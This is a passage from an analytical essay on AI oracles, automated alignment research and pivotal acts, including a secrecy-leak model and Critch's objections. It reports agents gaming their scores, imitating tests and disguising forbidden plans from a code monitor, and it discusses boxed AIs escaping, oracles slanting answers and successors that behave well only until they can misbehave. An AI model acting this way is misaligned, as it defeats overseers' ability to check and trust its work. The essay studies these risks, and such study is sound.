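For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper describing a method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Once an automatic monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program tested it. The agents could not use a stronger model's answers as training data.

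The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model scored 40 out of 100 on a deception test before training and 70 afterwards, the method scored 0.5, because the model had gained 30 of a possible 60 points. Each failure had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results. The geometric mean of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 is 0, although their ordinary average is 0.5, so an agent gained nothing by doing well on two tests if it made no progress on the third.

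For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's result on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also helped in nearly all audits by Petri, a tool that uses another AI to invent situations that might provoke the failure.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

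Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never found out how their ideas performed and so could not improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. In another experiment, the agents started from a human idea in 30 new runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so on these problems the agents didn't seem to need people to supply the ideas.

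### Whether the repairs made the models more capable

Chen and colleagues also tested each repaired model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow precise instructions. Knowledge stayed level or improved in eight of the ten cases, and mathematics did in seven. Instruction-following got worse in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so any single drop might be due to chance, but it would be surprising if all ten were. Overall, the repairs seem to have made the models slightly less capable.

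This is limited evidence against premise 4. The check rejected methods that made a model much less capable, and nobody was looking for methods that made it more capable. Three tests also leave out most of what an AI can do.

A thief would care more about what they could learn from the written methods, but most of these used familiar techniques. Nearly all the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and most of those against power seeking trained it to prefer one kind of answer to another. A rival wouldn't learn from either how to build a more powerful model. Some of the methods might help a bad principal, however. To make a model resist disguised requests, the agents combined safety training with a change to the internal activity that governs refusal, and somebody could presumably change that activity in the opposite direction to make a model refuse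 less. The repairs could also attract investment by making models easier to sell, which was one complaint about human-feedback training.

Other alignment research is harder to separate from capability. In "weak-to-strong" research, a weaker AI supervises the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AIs more capable than themselves. Suppose the weak model scores 60 on some task, and the strong model would score 80 if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model scores 75 after learning from the weak model's imperfect answers, the method has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 per cent of the gap. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports Anthropic's own figures, in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97 per cent of the gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23 per cent in seven.

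Here the safety score measures how well the stronger model performs, so a method that raises the score could help any developer get more out of a model when correct answers are scarce. The same answer serves both purposes, and the developer can't ask for one that helps only with safety.

### A weaker model repairing a stronger one

In the experiment most like asking for an aligned successor, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and gave it an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general capability index (158 against 156). Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not invent new training methods.

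In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and reached 65 per cent on an audit covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72 per cent.

This resembles asking an oracle only how to align a system that its users already know how to build. Anthropic supplied the model and its abilities, and Sonnet 5 supplied examples of better behaviour. Someone who stole the 2,400 examples would still need a comparable model to train. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the comparison used the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was optimising for. The experiment also covered only ten familiar failures, and a successor that behaved well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave might pass every such audit.

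The agents in the main experiments also sometimes cheated. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated the tests, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. None of them became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a system that was trying hard.

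### The same systems at work on AI development

Companies use models of the same generation to develop AI in general. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude at least does large parts under close direction. Anthropic found no area in which Claude works without human involvement.

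A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic calculated the figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out these tasks, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation, so Anthropic's models were assessing their own contribution to the company's work.

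OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) made a similar claim in the same month. It announces that the company has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and people still set the research priorities.

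All these figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The lack of full automation is also little reassurance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an earlier Anthropic report, argues that AI could speed up research substantially before it can do all of it.

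According to figures Anthropic has published, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development during a week in July went to safety. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports Anthropic's caution that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much computing power as training a leading model. With that caveat, the figures suggest that a company whose system can do both safety and other AI research uses it mostly for other research.

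### Research without a score

The agents do much worse when no test can measure their progress. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two AI papers that were not yet public to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that Chen and colleagues used. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions.

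They rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed ideas close to the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same faults.

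Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, the same model beat experienced researchers' ideas on alignment failures and failed clearly here. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Chen and colleagues gave the model a score to improve. Agents also do well on capability problems that have a score. Kirgis and colleagues list one project in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model and beat the human baseline.

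At present, what these systems can answer seems to depend more on whether the answer can be scored than on whether it is about safety. This is a problem for a group that wants only safety answers, because capability is usually easy to score, while answers to many of the hardest alignment questions are not. The plan to accept only answers with a formal proof had the same problem. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

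An alignment answer may also be wrong without any obvious sign. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no AI was trying to sabotage the research, automated research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developers would then build the next system, confident that they had aligned it.

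### One skill, or two kinds of answer

Some people will conclude from this that safety answers and capability answers can't be separated, because the same skill produces both. To make Chen and colleagues' agents work on capability, someone would mainly have to change the tests. The code is public, and Kirgis and colleagues mention a benchmark in which agents already train small models to answer questions better. OpenAI argues for building such systems because "an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Likewise, a group that builds an excellent alignment researcher has probably built an excellent capability researcher, and weak-to-strong research suggests that the answers themselves are sometimes the same.

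Others can reply that safety and capability research may take the same skill but still produce different answers. A chemist who can make a drug could probably make a poison, but the instructions for the drug may be no use to a poisoner. Premise 4 is about the answers, not the skill needed to produce them. Anyone who stole the agents' paper on curing sycophancy would learn how to make a model less sycophantic, but not how to make it more capable. On this view, a developer can guard the system, ask it only about safety and share the answers fairly freely.

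The second view fits the results on the ten failures better, so premise 4 looks false for modest repairs to familiar faults. But on this view the danger moves from the answer to the system, because anyone who stole the system could ask it anything, as with Bengio's predictor. It also depends on the developer continuing to ask only about safety. OpenAI's experience shows how easily resources move to other work. After the company restricted research on its Astra models in August, the computing power it gave them fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but an increase for other models offset about 85 per cent of that drop.

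Neither view has much evidence about the answers a pivotal act would need. For example, no agent has yet produced a theory of how training gives an AI its aims, so nobody can check how much such a theory reveals about capability.

People could test premise 4 more directly with the agents they already have. They could give the written methods for repairing alignment failures to one team of agents, withhold them from another, and ask both to make the same small model more capable. If the first team did no better, the methods would probably not be capability-relevant. The experiment would be much harder to run with answers to deeper questions about alignment, because researchers would first have to find out which answers were correct.

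## How long one group can keep the answers to itself

Even if the answers that would end the acute risk period are dangerous, one group might use them safely. It would have to finish before anyone else learned the answers or built their own oracle. The risk of a leak depends on how many months that takes and how many people know the answers.

### The six-month question

Two people argued about this in January 2018, in the comments on the LessWrong post *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means "existential risk"). The post advises people to focus on technical solutions rather than political or societal ones, because humanity seems to have a better record of solving technical problems.

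One commenter objected, using oracles as his example. He was evidently Kaj Sotala, since he calls *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) "my paper". Researchers had long debated whether a superintelligence would break out of its box and looked for ways to make it want to stay inside. Sotala pointed out that even complete success at keeping AIs boxed would be useless if other people had reasons to let their own AIs out.

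His summary of the paper, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), lists several such reasons. Owners might release an AI to make money, to keep up with competitors or to commit a crime. They might think it wrong to confine the AI, be confident it was safe, or be desperate, for instance because they were close to death. An AI could also be in control while still in its box if its advice to a company had never been wrong and no employee wanted to risk their job by ignoring it.

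Another commenter replied that everyone who had made a useful contribution to research on oracles already recognised that letting several organisations have an oracle for a significant time would be a "world-ending failure". The commenter said these researchers were really asking whether somebody with "the only Oracle AI for six months" could save the world rather than end it.

Sotala couldn't find this question in four papers on containment published between 2010 and 2016, which he said discuss only whether containment is feasible. He quoted the conclusion of one of them, *Thinking inside the box*, at length because it seemed to suggest that people might be safe once they had solved the technical problems. Armstrong (2013), which isn't on Sotala's list, has a similar focus. It examines extra layers of precautions for an oracle and warns that users could fall into traps or become dependent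 on the machine.

The other commenter stood by the claim, counting Armstrong among the useful contributors but not Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote one of the four papers and co-wrote another. The commenter said that all the useful contributors wanted a safe oracle in order to quickly gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world, and then reach a good future. The commenter admitted that this was hard to check, because nobody could have published such a plan in a serious academic journal in the 2010s, and asked for counterexamples.

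Sotala didn't look for any, and accepted that the other commenter might know better what the researchers thought. But he was frustrated that public discussion still focused on whether anyone can box a superintelligence, when a much more compelling objection was available. The other commenter said researchers didn't want to say publicly that they saw no route to a good outcome unless one aligned project seized a decisive advantage, because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

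Outsiders can't verify what the researchers privately believed. The claim is also partly circular, since the person making it decides whose contributions were useful. But both commenters agreed that containing an oracle is not enough. Neither explained why the period should be six months or what the holder would do each month.

### The condition for success

As a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum to someone asking *What are the risks of an oracle AI* points out, the owners have to stop other companies from destroying the world without destroying it themselves by accident. They also have to finish in time. If asking takes *a* months, checking *c*, building *b* and taking effect *e*, the plan works only if

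*a* + *c* + *b* + *e* < *L*,

where *L* is the holder's lead, meaning the number of months until any other group could be running a dangerous AI.

Suppose the holder needs one month to ask the oracle, three to check the answer, two to build what it describes and one for the result to take effect. The total is seven months, so a six-month lead is too short. Building computers and factories faster is hard, so the easiest way to save time is to check the answer for one month instead of three, which brings the total to five. A short lead therefore also increases steering risk, because the holder is likely to spend less time checking whether the oracle has slanted its answer.

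The lead can also shrink while the plan is under way. A rival might build a dangerous AI from its own research, build its own oracle and ask it for help, or get hold of the holder's answer. Suppose the holder starts with a twelve-month lead, five months more than the seven-month plan needs. If a rival would need three months to build a dangerous AI from a leaked answer, a leak before the end of the fourth month would defeat the plan. The holder gets the answer at the end of the first month, so it has to keep the answer secret for three months. If the rival has its chips and engineers ready and needs only one month, the holder has to keep the answer secret for five.

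### How long a secret lasts

Suppose each person who knows the answer has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in any given month, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep the secret for *m* months is then 0.999<sup>*nm*</sup>.

| People who know the answer | Secret lasts 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| 50 | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 200 | 30% | 9% | under 1% |

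In this model, doubling the number of people raises the risk of a leak as much as doubling the time. Fifty people are as likely to keep a secret for two years as 200 people are to keep it for six months.

The monthly chance of 0.1 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If it were 0.01 per cent, 200 people would have an 89 per cent chance of keeping the secret for six months. If it were 1 per cent, even 50 people would have only a 5 per cent chance. The model also leaves out burglars and hackers. If intruders had a 3 per cent chance each month of copying the answer from the group's computers, 50 people's chance of keeping the secret for six months would fall from 74 to 62 per cent.

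A holder can shorten the time in which an answer could leak by preparing everything else before asking the oracle for it. If 50 people know the answer for only the last two of the six months, there is a 90 per cent chance that it stays secret. But the holder then has only two months to check the answer, build what it describes and see it take effect.

One comparison is the Manhattan Project, which a commenter on the 2018 post listed among well-managed government projects despite its leaks to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, because even with stolen designs it had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Another commenter argued that AI would be much easier to hide, because nuclear weapons need large industrial sites while computers and mathematics are cheap and found everywhere. He expected that trying to stop information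 from spreading would be very expensive and would only delay the danger. This difference between AI and nuclear weapons is smaller now that training a leading AI takes an enormous data centre. But a rival company may already own one, and could then use a stolen AI design within weeks.

### Gaps between models and gaps between ideas

Six months is within the range of leads that AI companies have had. By rough estimates, the best openly released models trail the best private ones by about three months to a year or more, depending on the test. This gap may be a reasonable, though flawed, guide to how long one group would have the only oracle. Companies use their models privately before releasing them, so release dates can understate a lead. The nearest rival is usually another private company, which may be closer behind than any group that releases its models openly.

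The gap between models is a much weaker guide to how long an answer stays exclusive. A developer may know every method the leader uses and still have models a year behind the leader's because it has fewer chips. Conversely, two companies could have similar chips and models, but an oracle could have told one of them something that nobody else would have discovered for thirty years.

A lead in ideas can also be lost faster and less visibly than a lead in models. A rival that wants to match a model has to gather data, train for months and correct its mistakes, and the leader can usually see it catching up. If the important part of an answer fits into a paragraph, an engineer can memorize it and tell a competitor, and the holder can lose a thirty-year lead in an afternoon. The holder may not find out until the competitor has built something.

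### The pressure to ask first

An old online discussion of oracles argues that an oracle's owner is more or less forced to ask it dangerous questions, because anyone who can build an oracle has to expect that others will soon build one too and ask it foolish things.

Sotala describes a similar pressure between AIs. Suppose two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to act first, so an AI may act even when its chance of success is slim, if waiting would reduce that chance further.

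The same reasoning applies to two groups of people with oracles. Suppose a group has a 30 per cent chance of ending the acute risk period safely if it asks for an aligned successor today, and a 60 per cent chance if it first spends a year on easier questions and learns to check the answers properly. If there is also a 60 per cent chance that the other group acts during that year, waiting succeeds only 24 per cent of the time (0.4 × 60), so the group asks today. Waiting is better only if the chance of being overtaken is below 50 per cent. The other group makes the same calculation, so both ask today, although each would do better if it could rely on the other to wait.

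How much a group hurries depends on how close it thinks its rival is. If a company keeps its progress secret to protect its answers, its competitors have to guess how far along it is, and those who overestimate will hurry needlessly.

Hurrying also changes which questions the holder asks first. A careful holder would probably begin with questions whose answers people can test and that reveal little about AI, such as how to find hidden chips. A holder that expects to be overtaken within months may ask for the successor design first. If it acts on a bad answer, the harm may spread beyond the failed plan. Sotala warns that an AI that acted too early might kill hundreds of millions of people without winning, and that the resulting disorder would weaken institutions and make the next failure worse. People who built something dangerous from an unchecked answer could cause the same harm.

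### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that intending to perform a pivotal act does harm, whether or not anyone performs it. He summarises his reasons in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), a sequel to his longer criticism of such intentions.

Critch gives the example of a laboratory that plans to destroy everyone else's graphics processors. Other laboratories will fear that it is about to do something drastic and end the world by mistake. Their fear and desperation then push them to attempt pivotal acts of their own first, which shortens the lead that the first laboratory's plan depends on.

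Such a laboratory also has to employ people who are willing to break property laws and ignore national borders. Critch writes that, to the head of a technology company, an employee who would do that to strangers for the greater good might also steal a copy of the AI on a thumb drive and use it against his employer, if their ideas of the greater good differed. A group that selects people for their readiness to break rules in a good cause may therefore have a monthly leak risk well above 0.1 per cent.

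Some pivotal acts, such as building a brain scanner or offering governments a way to track chips, would alarm a group's rivals less than destroying their computers would. But Critch's objection still applies to a secret plan to build an aligned successor, because a rival that hears of the plan can't tell whether the successor will be aligned or whom it will obey.

Critch still wants humanity to change course, but through what he calls a "pivotal process", in which many institutions each carry out part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet is far more secure and a network of devices can use non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices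 in their own territories. He thinks the process is safer because it doesn't change the whole world at once, and more feasible because it doesn't cause the same alarm or require the same kind of staff, though he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

Yudkowsky, in a reply that appears to be his, objects that Critch's proposal sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asks who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He says he chose burning all graphics processors as his own example to be frank about how frightening such things are. He argues that nobody can judge whether Critch's proposal is less scary until Critch is less vague.

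Other commenters added details, most of which weakened the proposal. One, who knew computer security well, defended the idea that engineers can build unhackable systems without help from superhuman AI. Such a system uses specialised hardware, runs code that no one can alter, accepts very few inputs and compares the results of several computers. Another commenter replied that a system for detecting rogue AI can't be like this, because it has to process a vast range of inputs with complicated software that people constantly update. The first commenter also doubted that the pulse devices were much different from missiles. If the system wrongly identified a rogue AI, it would fire a missile by mistake, and if it suspected one in China or Russia, it would fire into another country.

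These replies seriously weaken the case for the immune system but do less to weaken the general idea of a process. States already share the work of inspecting nuclear materials without a world dictatorship, and Plan A would have the United States and China share the work of inspecting data centres. Yudkowsky's demand for details applies equally to a plan for one group with an oracle, whose proponents also have to explain what happens to a country that won't cooperate.

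### Whether sharing the work spreads the answers

A pivotal process involves more people and probably takes longer, and both make secrecy harder. If five institutions each had 200 people who knew a dangerous answer, the chance that all 1,000 kept it secret for six months would be about 1 in 400, at the same 0.1 per cent monthly risk per person. If each institution let only ten people see it, the chance would go back up to 74 per cent. But everyone else would be installing equipment whose design they weren't allowed to read, and governments are unlikely to accept that from one another.

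The members can also divide the answer among themselves. One state might make a sensor and another the software, with neither needing the full design. This works for machines with separate parts, provided that someone trustworthy can check how the parts fit together. It would be much less reliable for an AI design that depends mostly on a single idea, because anyone who learned that idea would know nearly everything important about the design.

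Sharing can also lengthen the lead. Suppose the holder is six months ahead of its three nearest rivals, and the next group is two years behind. A plan that takes eighteen months would take too long for the holder alone. If the three rivals join, they no longer have to steal the answer or race to build their own, and the plan has six months to spare. Joining also removes much of the pressure to ask first, as long as each member can see that the others have stopped. The group that is two years behind would still catch up at once if it obtained a dangerous answer.

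Sharing the answers therefore makes disclosure a much bigger problem when they contain the design of an aligned successor. It hardly matters for the design of a chip-tracking system, because the system's users might have to publish that anyway to persuade other governments to adopt it. In either case, the members would need to agree on who keeps the oracle. They could require several members to approve each question, but a member with a private copy could ask it anything without approval.
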